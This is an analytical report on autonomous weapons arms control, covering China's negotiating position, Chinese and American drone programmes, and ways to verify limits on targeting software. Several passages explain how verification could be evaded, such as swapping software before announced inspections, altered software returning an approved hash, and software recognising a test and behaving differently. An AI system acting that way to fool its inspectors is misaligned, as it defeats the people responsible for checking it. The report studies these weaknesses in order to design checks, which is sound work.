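An operator can approve or veto a strike only if a link carries information to the operator and an answer back. Some operators steer drones through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so investigators who find no antenna can rule out approval, a veto and a remote stop command only if they also find no trace of a cable. An antenna or a cable shows only that control was possible. The timing of strikes might reveal more. If a dozen drones struck a dozen vehicles within two seconds, and the unit had one operator, that operator did not approve or veto each strike. But an outsider would seldom know how many operators there were or when each drone had found its target.

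A state could demonstrate a stop command by inviting observers to a test range and calling off a drone in mid-attack. This would show only that the command worked on that drone with the software installed that day. Even a failed demonstration would not prove a violation under China's "as needed" wording, because the state could reply that this type of drone did not need the feature.

Area and duration are easier to observe. Radar can track some drones, and craters show where they struck. However, a commander's limits for a particular mission are secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a flight exceeded them. Two governments would have to agree on numbers in advance, such as a maximum flight time without a link, but the expert group's list never contained any numbers. China wanted to keep the limit on types of target, which is harder to check. A burnt-out school bus may mean that the army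 allowed attacks on buses, or that the software mistook the bus for a troop carrier.

Human judgment leaves the fewest traces outside the army that exercises it. An outsider cannot see whether a commander thought carefully or acted in good faith. The evidence is in orders, test reports and review decisions, which the state keeps to itself. A traceability requirement would have helped by obliging states to field weapons whose actions someone could reconstruct afterwards, and an investigator could then have asked for the records. The adopted report no longer includes that requirement, and Türkiye declared that nothing in the report should oblige a state to share source code or training data.

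## Banning use, permitting development, and what the Chinese military is building

The report the expert group adopted in September 2026 contains little about developing or producing autonomous weapons, after late cuts to the passages on both. The remaining text is close to what China offered in April 2018, when its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. Meanwhile, the PLA is building drone swarms and uncrewed combat aircraft. Public sources seldom show whether a person or software chooses their targets.

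### Why it matters which act a rule forbids

Countries research, prototype, test, produce and deploy a weapon, and some export it, before anyone uses it in war. A treaty can ban any of these activities, and arms control treaties have differed widely in which ones they ban.

| Text | Develop | Produce | Possess | Transfer | Use | China a party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ weapons, 1925 | – | – | – | – | Banned | Yes |
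| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | By implication | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | – | – | – | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mine treaty, 1997 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | No |
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 (a proposal) | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | – |
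| China's offer, April 2018 (a proposal) | – | – | – | – | Banned | – |

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, is the closest precedent for a ban on use alone. Many parties reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used gas first, so they kept producing it. Germany and the Allies held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them on each other's armies, partly for fear of retaliation. Iraq had belonged to the protocol for decades when it gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession as well, and inspectors have since watched its parties destroy their stocks.

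A ban on the use of autonomous weapons would likewise leave China and the United States free to build, train with and stockpile thousands of them. Each would have reason to, because the threat of retaliation would be the main thing deterring the other from breaking the ban. Neither would get any warning of a breach, since the breach would be the attack itself. An army preparing to use gas had to fill shells and move them to the front, but a drone that normally waits for its operator's approval may need only a different setting to attack without it.

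There are still decent arguments for banning only use. The cameras, chips and image recognition in these weapons also guide delivery drones and farm machinery, so a ban on developing the weapons would be hard to write. Armies may also have to build a few to learn how to shoot them down. Development has no obvious starting point either. The American negotiators of the 1972 treaty on missile defences took development to begin with field tests of a prototype, because neither side could look inside the other's laboratories. Engineers can test much of an autonomous weapon's targeting software in simulation, so that definition would miss much of the work.

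### What China offered in April 2018, and what came after

A few days before the expert group met from 9 to 13 April 2018, China released a working paper that contained its five characteristics but left out the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016. The paper also warned against any prejudged outcome that might "impede the development of AI technology", according to Kania's 2018 essay on the American legal site Lawfare, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

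On the last day, a Chinese delegate said China wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. That day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), as the treaty coalition then called itself, welcomed China as one of four new supporters of a ban, bringing its list to 26 countries. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation answered that it supported banning use, "but not development or production", in the words of the coalition's record of the meeting, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018).

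The list made China look closer to Austria or Brazil than it was. But France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all explicitly rejected negotiations on new law that week, so China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that wanted them. The protocol China proposed in 2016 had also concerned use, but its answer to the campaigners ruled out a more generous reading. The answer also made China's offer narrower than its model, the blinding laser protocol, which bans transfer as well. A ban on transfer could matter more to China than to most countries, since it is a major exporter of armed drones.

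China's later papers are vaguer on development. China (2022) asked states to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". The phrase appears in a passage about acceptable weapons, and China did not explain what restraint would involve or who would check for it. In the same paper, China left each country to decide its own measures "based on their own national situation" and warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities".

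For unacceptable weapons, China proposed an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". On its face, that wording covers development and possession as well as use, which would be an advance on China's 2018 position. But China again cited the blinding laser protocol as the example to follow, and that protocol lets states develop and keep the weapons. China has published nothing since that settles whether the ban would cover development and possession. China's *Working paper* (2025) lists "strengthening national responsibilities" first among its proposals and calls for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". It criticizes the irresponsible transfer of conventional weapons in general but contains no limit on developing autonomous ones.

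Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing in the summer of 2026 that China and the United States should discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel who also spoke, wanted the two countries to lead the rule-making without waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Neither government has publicly taken up the moratorium.

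### What public sources show about Chinese weapons

The PLA is clearly pursuing "intelligentized" warfare. *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats it as the dominant form of future conflict, according to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025). The 2022 Party congress gave the armed forces a mandate to pursue it, and they are moving from networked warfare towards AI and automation, according to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration*. But the term covers data analysis and influence operations as well as weapons, so it doesn't help much in judging a particular drone.

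The label "autonomous" needs the same care. Kania (2020) found in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that Chinese weapons advertised as autonomous built mostly on the country's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders could hardly evaluate how sophisticated they were. An aircraft may take off, hold formation and avoid obstacles without help while a person picks every target, and footage of the flight would not show that.

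Swarms are the best documented. On 25 March 2026 the military channel of China's state broadcaster showed a full operation by Atlas, a system that consists of a Swarm-2 launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. In September a research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, published an assessment of Chinese swarms. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, summarises the assessment. According to CETC, swarms of identical drones can regroup on their own after losses or jamming, divide up tasks, and perform "autonomous target screening" by combining what several drones detect.

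Screening may mean only that software distinguishes vehicles from trees and sends the result to an officer in the command vehicle. If the swarm also assigns drones to the vehicles it has found, and nobody intervenes, it is selecting its own targets. CETC claims that swarms can go from reconnaissance to precision strikes and damage assessment, but the summary does not specify who orders the strikes. CETC has an interest in making swarms sound advanced, so its admissions are more convincing than its claims. It admits that swarms still struggle with small targets against cluttered backgrounds, that mixing different types of drone remains difficult, and that the industry pays too much attention to hype.

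One of CETC's aims is in tension with China's diplomatic position. The institute includes "autonomous learning and evolution" among five capabilities an effective swarm needs, and describes "fully autonomous online evolution" as a frontier still to reach. In Geneva, China lists evolution as one of the five characteristics of a weapon it would ban. Its diplomats mean learning that goes beyond human expectations, so engineers might avoid the conflict by keeping a swarm's learning within bounds. That would be hard to guarantee in battle, where the swarm would be learning from an enemy trying to confuse it.

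Some swarm displays have no bearing on targeting. A Chinese team set a world record with 116 underwater drones that performed a coordinated show (Hively, 2026, *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*). The show required precise navigation, but the drones had nothing to identify or attack.

The clearest Chinese example of software choosing a target, and one of the oldest, is the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that Israel sold China in the 1990s. A Chinese manufacturer later exhibited a close equivalent, the ASN-301. How these weapons work is well understood, so the evidence is much better than for swarms, but there is little evidence of how many the PLA has or how it would use them. Chinese firms also make small loitering munitions with cameras. The public material on these shows an operator's screen at most, and does not show what the software does once the link is lost.

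There is plenty of public footage of China's uncrewed combat aircraft and vessels, but almost none of the public evidence concerns targeting. The September 2025 parade in Beijing included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In August 2026 state media released footage of three types of air force drone working together, including the new GJ-3A. A parade or promotional film is fair evidence that an aircraft exists, but it cannot show whether a pilot in a neighbouring jet would choose the drone's targets, because that depends on software and procedure.

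A video posted the same month on the PLA's own website, China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), is a small example of the difficulty. It shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat. Image recognition or a soldier watching a screen could pick out a single boat on open water equally easily, and the caption mentions neither.

In AI-assisted targeting, drones and software find targets for other weapons to hit. *敵に勝利するための鍵を握る変数！ 無人機が作戦体系の最前線へ* (2026), a Japanese-language article from People's Daily Online, reports that the PLA's drones have moved from gathering information to precision strikes and now give the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, a new source of target data. People's Daily belongs to the Communist Party, so the article is a reliable guide to what the Party wants readers to know. The arrangement is not an autonomous weapon as long as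 an officer approves each missile strike. It could become one if software sent the coordinates straight to the launcher, and satellites would not detect that change.

Purchasing records are less showy but probably more reliable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, nearly four a day. Such notices show what kinds of products the PLA is buying, but they reveal little about how autonomous the finished weapons are, and they leave out secret purchases.

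Apart from the radar hunters, public evidence does not establish whether any Chinese weapon selects its targets without a person. Chinese developers have seen from the war in Ukraine why armies want such weapons. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) rates Beijing's study of that war as the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting in it.

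### Officers, machines and the Party

Each PLA commander makes decisions with a political commissar, and the unit's Party committee supervises the most important ones, according to *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), an article on the drone news site DroneXL. In 2018 Kania drew the natural inference that an army reluctant to give its own officers much discretion would be even more reluctant to give it to machines.

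Some PLA writers now argue that the system is too slow. From July to November 2026, PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, ran at least four articles in favour of giving frontline units more freedom, according to a DroneXL article based on a South China Morning Post report. An October commentary complained that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. It proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, while strategic and campaign-level operations stayed under central command.

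In November two researchers from the Air Force Research Institute described how Ukrainian units use Delta, a battlefield data system. Troops can strike without asking again if the target is inside their assigned area and a superior has delegated the authority beforehand. The researchers were writing about soldiers, but an officer would program the same two things into a drone: an area and an advance authorisation. China's delegate in Geneva had objected two months earlier to a clause that might exclude advance authorisation. If the PLA becomes comfortable with this arrangement for its troops, it will find it easier to accept for its weapons.

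Distrust of officers could even lead the Party to favour machines, because software does not disobey, defect or panic. But a single software error can affect every drone in a swarm at once, which a cautious Party leadership would have good reason to fear.

Newspaper articles show what officers are free to discuss, but they don't show what commanders have ordered. PLA Daily also prints speculation. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026) examines a full page from January 2025 on how artificial general intelligence would change war. Still, human command is a persistent theme in Chinese writing. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), which draws on PLA Daily among other sources, says soldiers remain the "ultimate decision makers" on when to enter or leave an operation. It says the biggest challenge in combining people and machines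 is ensuring that people can take over at any time. Yet it also expects hypersonic weapons and swarms to bring an era of "flash wars" in which combat between autonomous systems "might be the only way out", so human command may give way in the situations where it would matter most.

*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps Chinese official, military and academic writing and finds that "Party-led human control" is one of its defining principles. Control in this sense ensures that weapons obey the leadership, whereas the Red Cross wants control to protect the people a weapon might hit. A stop command serves both purposes, but a limit on how long a drone may search a town does little for the Party's authority, which may be partly why China's diplomats opposed such a limit.

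### American programmes of the same kind

The United States has been building similar weapons, often with China explicitly in mind. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon said it wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day, in a passage that Harvard's Belfer Center quotes. In 2025 the US Air Force flew prototypes of two uncrewed fighters of its own, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. American AI-assisted targeting, as used in the war with Iran, is more advanced than anything China has publicly documented.

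Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, is public, and the Belfer Center contrasts this with the secrecy of other countries' policies. But the Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons that have passed the directive's senior review, so a Chinese analyst looking at a new American drone has to guess how it selects targets, much as an American analyst does with Atlas.

### Three readings of China's position

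On 13 April 2018, the day China's delegate called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. Starting from this coincidence, Kania suggested that China was being deliberately ambiguous so that it could side with supporters of a ban and remain free to build such weapons. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics would implicitly legitimise any weapon that lacked one of them. She noted that a 2011 PLA dictionary included a much broader concept, an "artificial intelligence weapon" that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets.

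Her argument also rests on what the PLA calls legal warfare, the use of law to delegitimise an opponent and restrict what it can do. Democracies are more sensitive to public opinion, so public support for a ban would put more pressure on the United States than on China. She offered this as a possibility worth considering, and acknowledged that China had accepted some arms control treaties that constrained it.

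In its article on the September 2026 talks, Xinhua blamed the United States and Russia for the deletions and left out China's requests for similar ones, which fits Kania's reading. China's abstention on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution fits less well, because supporting the resolution could have left Washington looking isolated at almost no disadvantage to China. Kania's case would be stronger if China began pressing for prohibitions tailored to American programmes, or if internal instructions to Chinese diplomats came to light that supported it. China's ambiguity may also have a more modest purpose. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson see it as a way to balance international cooperation with national security, which need not involve restraining other countries.

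A second explanation is that China is hedging until it catches up. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) finds that Chinese writing on military AI shows considerable admiration for American leadership and concentrates on catching up. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET) gives a similar picture, based on 59 Chinese-language journal articles in which defence experts described the obstacles facing the PLA. A ban on use alone would suit a country in this position, because it would stop the leader from using what it already has while the follower kept building.

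Nuclear testing is a precedent. China carried out its last test in July 1996, announced a moratorium and signed the test ban treaty two months later, after finishing the series it wanted. If autonomous weapons follow the same pattern, China should become more willing to limit development as its own weapons improve. A Chinese official linking "mature conditions" to the state of technology would also support this reading. But the CSET articles date from 2020 to 2022, before the mass use of drones in Ukraine, and China now makes most of the world's small drones. It may already have caught up in the weapons that matter most here, yet its position on development has not changed.

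The remaining possibility is that Chinese officials worry about accidents and loss of control. Three of the five characteristics describe a weapon that nobody controls, that nobody can stop, and that changes in ways nobody expected. Scholars outside the military share this concern. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued in 2026 that large language models have serious deficiencies in predictability, stability and security, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese delegates have also told interviewers that they fear weapons with no human oversight, particularly American ones.

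If worry about losing control drives China's policy, it should show in decisions that involve some sacrifice. Evidence would include a PLA rule that every weapon must have a stop command, a programme that the PLA delayed after failed safety tests, or an offer to exchange accident information with American forces. In Geneva in September, however, China asked for deactivation features only "as needed", which suggests that worry is not driving policy. The PLA could also worry about control and still build the weapons, provided it believes it can control them.

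Hedging probably best explains why China separated use from development, and worry best explains which weapons it condemned. Kania's account of a campaign to restrain rivals is plausible for 2018 but weaker for the years since, when China has passed up easy chances to wage one. Motives may also differ between institutions. A diplomat can sincerely fear uncontrollable weapons while an engineer at a state arms company works on swarms that learn. Qi (2026) notes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both China and the United States regard AI as a key factor in the future military balance.

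American policy has a similar gap between statements and programmes. American diplomats tell other governments that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, but when Anthropic refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons, the government told agencies to phase out the company's products. In Geneva the American delegation helped delete safeguards that resemble the Pentagon's own. A Chinese official could explain this as an attempt to write rules for others, a wish to keep options open while the technology improves, or a compromise by a military that worries about accidents but builds the weapons anyway. The official could at least compare American conduct with a published directive, whereas the PLA has not published an equivalent, so outsiders cannot tell whether its programmes depart from its own rules.

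## How a limit on targeting software could be checked

A technician can replace a drone's targeting software, or change one setting, in minutes without altering anything a photograph would show. Pictures of an airfield therefore show how many drones an army has, but not how many need a person's approval to attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that when a weapon finds, tracks and ranks targets and a person only gives the signal to fire, converting it to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

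A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. This worked because the difference was physical and either side's experts could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does from its internal numbers, but their methods do not yet give results that experts generally accept.

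A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check than a limit on targeting software, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) would prefer such a ban for that reason but considers it too late, since about 40 countries already own armed drones. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, considers a ban on all military AI infeasible and sees more potential in restricting specific uses. The rules that governments might accept therefore depend on software.

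### Preparation, use and responsibility

Suppose a drone hits a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait, and the boat's government suspects that no person chose the target. Checks could help that government in three ways:

- **Detecting preparation** means finding out before the attack that the other side has built forbidden weapons or installed forbidden software.
- **Detecting use** means establishing that this attack took place without the human control that the rule required.
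- **Proving responsibility** means showing which state launched the drone, and which commander ordered or allowed the attack.

A rival has time to protest or arm itself only if it detects preparations to break the limit. Detecting the banned software in use comes too late to save the patrol boat, but it may discourage the next attack. Proof of who was responsible allows punishment, and it can also show whether the attack was deliberate or a malfunction, which both governments would urgently want to know.

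Cold War verification focused on preparations for using weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, explains that this made sense for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because they need special materials and equipment. A simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. Kallenborn therefore wants investigators to focus on the use of autonomous weapons instead.

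### Features that an inspector can see

An inspector can check a drone for a radio receiver, a cockpit, a camera, a computer and a warhead. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, infers that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator is probably meant to operate alone, but a weapon with a link may be meant to operate alone too.

Kallenborn argues that the absence of a chip designed for AI is strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capability, while its presence is inconclusive. This holds for drones that recognise objects by camera, but not for radar-hunting drones such as the Harpy, which found their targets in the 1990s without such a chip. Even for camera drones, checking for a chip is becoming less useful, because drones with terminal guidance, which follow a target that a person has chosen, also need a camera and a capable computer. The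 permitted and forbidden weapons therefore carry the same parts.

A warhead is a reasonably good way to tell large armed drones from unarmed ones, but a soldier can arm a small delivery quadcopter by strapping a grenade to it.

Designers could also make conversion harder. An article from the World Economic Forum (2022) suggests building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processors and the firing circuits. An inspector could trace the wiring, which is more permanent than software. CSET's *AI Verification* focuses on the related question of whether a system contains an AI and which functions that AI could command. Separating the circuits would help with an aircraft that launches missiles, because software could steer the aircraft but not fire the missiles. It would not help with a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because any software that can steer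 the drone can also carry out the attack.

### Counting platforms

Two governments could limit the number of armed drones, regardless of the software they run. Each would declare how many it has of each type and where it keeps them, and the other would check the declarations by satellite and by visiting bases. States have exchanged photographs of their weapon types, along with data such as the gun calibre and unladen weight of tanks, under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which is still in force. Altmann suggests doing the same for uncrewed weapons and adding their size.

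The method produces a number that both sides can check and that does not change when software is reloaded. It works best for large, expensive weapons that exist in small numbers, such as uncrewed jets and ships, and badly for small drones. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones, and a warehouse holding ten thousand of them looks like any other warehouse.

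A cap on the number of drones would also restrict weapons the rule isn't meant to cover. An army would have to give up remotely piloted drones, which nobody proposes to ban, to reassure its rival about autonomous ones. The cap would limit how many autonomous weapons a state could have on the first day of a war, but it wouldn't show whether the state had any.

### Inspecting the code

In principle, the two governments could review one version of the software, agree that it always waits for a person's approval, and compute its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Inspectors would then choose drones at a base, compute the hash of the software on each, and compare it with the agreed one.

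If the strings match, the drone carries the reviewed software at that moment. The comparison is quick and reliable, and inspectors do not have to understand the code again at each visit. The difficulties lie elsewhere:

- The first review may miss something. Gubrud points out that even clearly written and well-documented software can be hard to interpret, and a state could obscure it deliberately. If the software includes a neural network, reviewers can copy its millions of numbers exactly without knowing how it will behave in a new scene.
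- The forbidden feature may be a setting. Kallenborn notes that lethal autonomy might be just an option on an otherwise remotely operated weapon. The program would then have the same hash whether the option is on or off, unless the inspectors also fingerprint the configuration files.
- A drone's own computer may give a false answer. If inspectors ask it to compute the hash, altered software could simply return the approved string. They would need to read the memory chips with their own equipment, which the owner is unlikely to welcome.
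- Armies change their software often, for instance to cope with new jamming, and each new version would need a new review.

Even if inspectors could always recognise forbidden software on a drone they examined, they would still need to know how many drones to examine.

### Fifty forbidden drones in a thousand

A base has 1,000 drones, and 50 of them carry forbidden software. Inspectors pick drones at random. The first is clean with a probability of 950/1,000. If it is, 949 clean drones remain among 999, so the second is clean with a probability of 949/999, and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions gives the chance that an inspection of n drones misses all 50:

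C(950, n) / C(1000, n)

If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 are forbidden, the chance that inspecting n randomly chosen drones finds none of them is C(950, n)/C(1000, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b drones from a. For n = 57 this chance is about 0.049, so 57 inspections have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one forbidden drone.

The table gives the number of inspections needed for the same 95 percent chance in other cases.

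| Drones in the fleet | With forbidden software | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |

A fleet ten times as large needs only two more inspections if the forbidden share stays at 5 percent. Relatively few inspections can therefore catch large violations, which are the ones that change the military balance, but sampling is a poor way to catch small ones. Detection also depends on how well inspectors recognise the software. If they miss it in half the forbidden drones they examine, 57 inspections find a violation only about three times in four.

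Suppose that 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 carry forbidden targeting software, and that changing the software takes five minutes per drone. One technician could convert all 50 in a little over four hours. If inspectors announce their visit a day ahead, the technician can load the permitted software on those drones beforehand and restore the forbidden version afterwards. The inspectors would then find no violation even if they examined all 1,000 drones, and their results would not show which software the drones ran the following week.

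Surprise inspections would stop the owner from removing forbidden software in advance, but not from installing it later. The owner could keep the file on a server and install it on the first day of a war, so even a perfect surprise inspection in peacetime would find nothing. For this reason, Altmann considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

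Sampling works much better on things that do not change after inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing one in every thousand security devices that leave a factory. If an attacker put 1,000 tampered devices into the production line, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and a physically altered device stays altered. Inspectors could try to keep a drone's software from changing by sealing its memory and data ports, but the seals would also prevent legitimate updates. That would be less of a problem for a peacetime reserve in storage than for a unit at the front.

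### Secure chips and computing centres

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 proposed many ways to verify agreements on AI, mostly for the largest models. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. It focuses on general-purpose systems and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for coordination.

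Aarne and Petrie propose putting a "guarantee processor" next to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could produce verifiable statements about what the AI chip has done, or block what the rules forbid. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. In a drone, such a processor could withhold steering commands until it received an operator's approval. This would solve the reloading problem, because new software could not bypass the processor.

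A drone's owner could bypass a limit built into its chip, however, by having a mechanic connect another computer directly to the motors. A small computer that can recognise targets costs a few hundred dollars. Armies would also hesitate to fly drones containing a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips. In battle, that would let an enemy disable the drones.

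Monitoring computing centres is more promising for the largest AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe that states could eventually become confident in these checks, although many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Their scheme covers activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months. On military limits, they concede that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications."

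Recognising a truck is a narrow application. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how detection weakens as a computing centre shrinks, measuring size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip:

- At 10,000 chips, a centre draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on such a small building. Satellites can usually find it.
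- At 1,000 chips, its air-cooled chillers resemble those of a hospital or a supermarket.
- At 100 chips, it fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive outward sign.

The lowest threshold among the proposals compared would bring computing clusters under monitoring from the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An engineer can train a small vehicle-recognition model on a single workstation, so even that threshold would not cover such training.

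Finding the workstation would not prove much either, because a model that recognises trucks for a traffic authority learns from similar pictures in the same way. The instruction to attack without waiting for approval makes a weapon autonomous, and a programmer can write it without training a model, so it would leave no trace at any computing centre.

Monitoring could reveal more about large models that help officers choose targets, because those run on many chips in known places. It would show that an officer used the model, but not whether the officer thought about its answer. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a source told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers, programs that screen how customers use its models, could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before a strike. The company that runs the model is better placed to check this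 than any foreign inspector.

### Witnessed tests

Observers at a test range could jam a drone's radio link and see whether it crashes, flies home, continues to the target its operator chose, or picks another one. If it picks another, they have seen an autonomous attack. Flying home proves little, because the owner can change the software afterwards. The same is true of a demonstrated stop command.

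Software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. Baker and colleagues mention the same risk in outside tests of publicly available AI products. A drone could use its stored satellite pictures to recognise a foreign test range.

Another method, watching for unannounced tests, offers the best chance of detecting preparation. Gubrud and Altmann argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials under full autonomy, which a state would find hard to conceal. Satellites, radar and intercepted radio signals could all help detect them, and Altmann would also require states to admit observers to military manoeuvres. The argument is strongest for swarms, because hundreds of drones over a test range are conspicuous, and coordinated attacks with little radio traffic from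 the ground would be suspicious.

The argument has weakened since 2013, partly because engineers now do more testing in simulation. States at war can also test in combat. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. China and the United States are not at war with each other, so they depend more on test ranges at home. Even there, an observer could seldom tell whether a person or software chose the targets.

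### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can verify the absence of an autonomous option in software. They propose proving afterwards that a person ordered a particular attack. The scheme assumes a treaty that requires a human decision for each use of force, and it works as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
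2. When the operator orders the attack, a device in the console computes a hash of that record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open to everyone.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. The second box also detects the shot and notes when it happened.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes periodically. The state keeps the records.
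5. If another state disputes a strike, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

Suppose the console's box records an order at 14:02:07, and the weapon's box records a shot at 14:02:09 and stores the console's hash beside it. These records show that the order came first and that the console and the weapon were in contact. If the weapon's box records the shot but holds no hash, the weapon fired without a recorded order. Anyone who stole the organisation's entire archive would have only meaningless strings.

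Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting before checking it, perhaps months and probably not much more than a year. It would choose strikes to check at random or in response to suspicions, for example after a reaction that seemed too fast for a person. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data back to the console just beforehand. Altmann expects low costs because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks.

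This is the best-developed proposal for checking human control, and it protects secrets far better than code inspection does. It has several weaknesses, and Altmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied ways to cheat.

A hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true. An army could film an actor at the controls while a program sent the commands, although keeping this up for thousands of strikes would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

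An army could also keep some drones without boxes. The treaty would require every remotely operated weapon to have one, so a wreck without a box would be evidence of a breach if someone found it and could show who had launched the drone.

Jamming is a bigger problem, because the scheme needs a working link at the moment of the attack, and armies most want autonomy for drones that lose that link. For a drone with terminal guidance, the console could seal its record when the operator locks on to the target, while the link still works. Gubrud and Altmann had no reason to provide for drones that search for targets alone, because the treaty they had in mind would prohibit them.

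If governments allowed drones with targeting software within limits, an army could seal a mission file before launch, listing the permitted area, flight time and types of target. Investigators could later compare the file with the place and time of the strike. This check would need no radio link during the flight. It would show whether an army kept to its own limits, but not whether those limits were sensible.

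An order from a person may involve very little thought. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator must move a cursor over each target or could just say "Go" to a whole group. In February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that attributed the strike to Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which had used old data that still classed the school as a military compound. If a person approved that target, a sealed record would show compliance with a rule on human orders, but it might leave open how much thought the person gave the decision. It would also preserve what the person had seen on the screen, which an inquiry into responsibility would need.

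### Evidence from the battlefield

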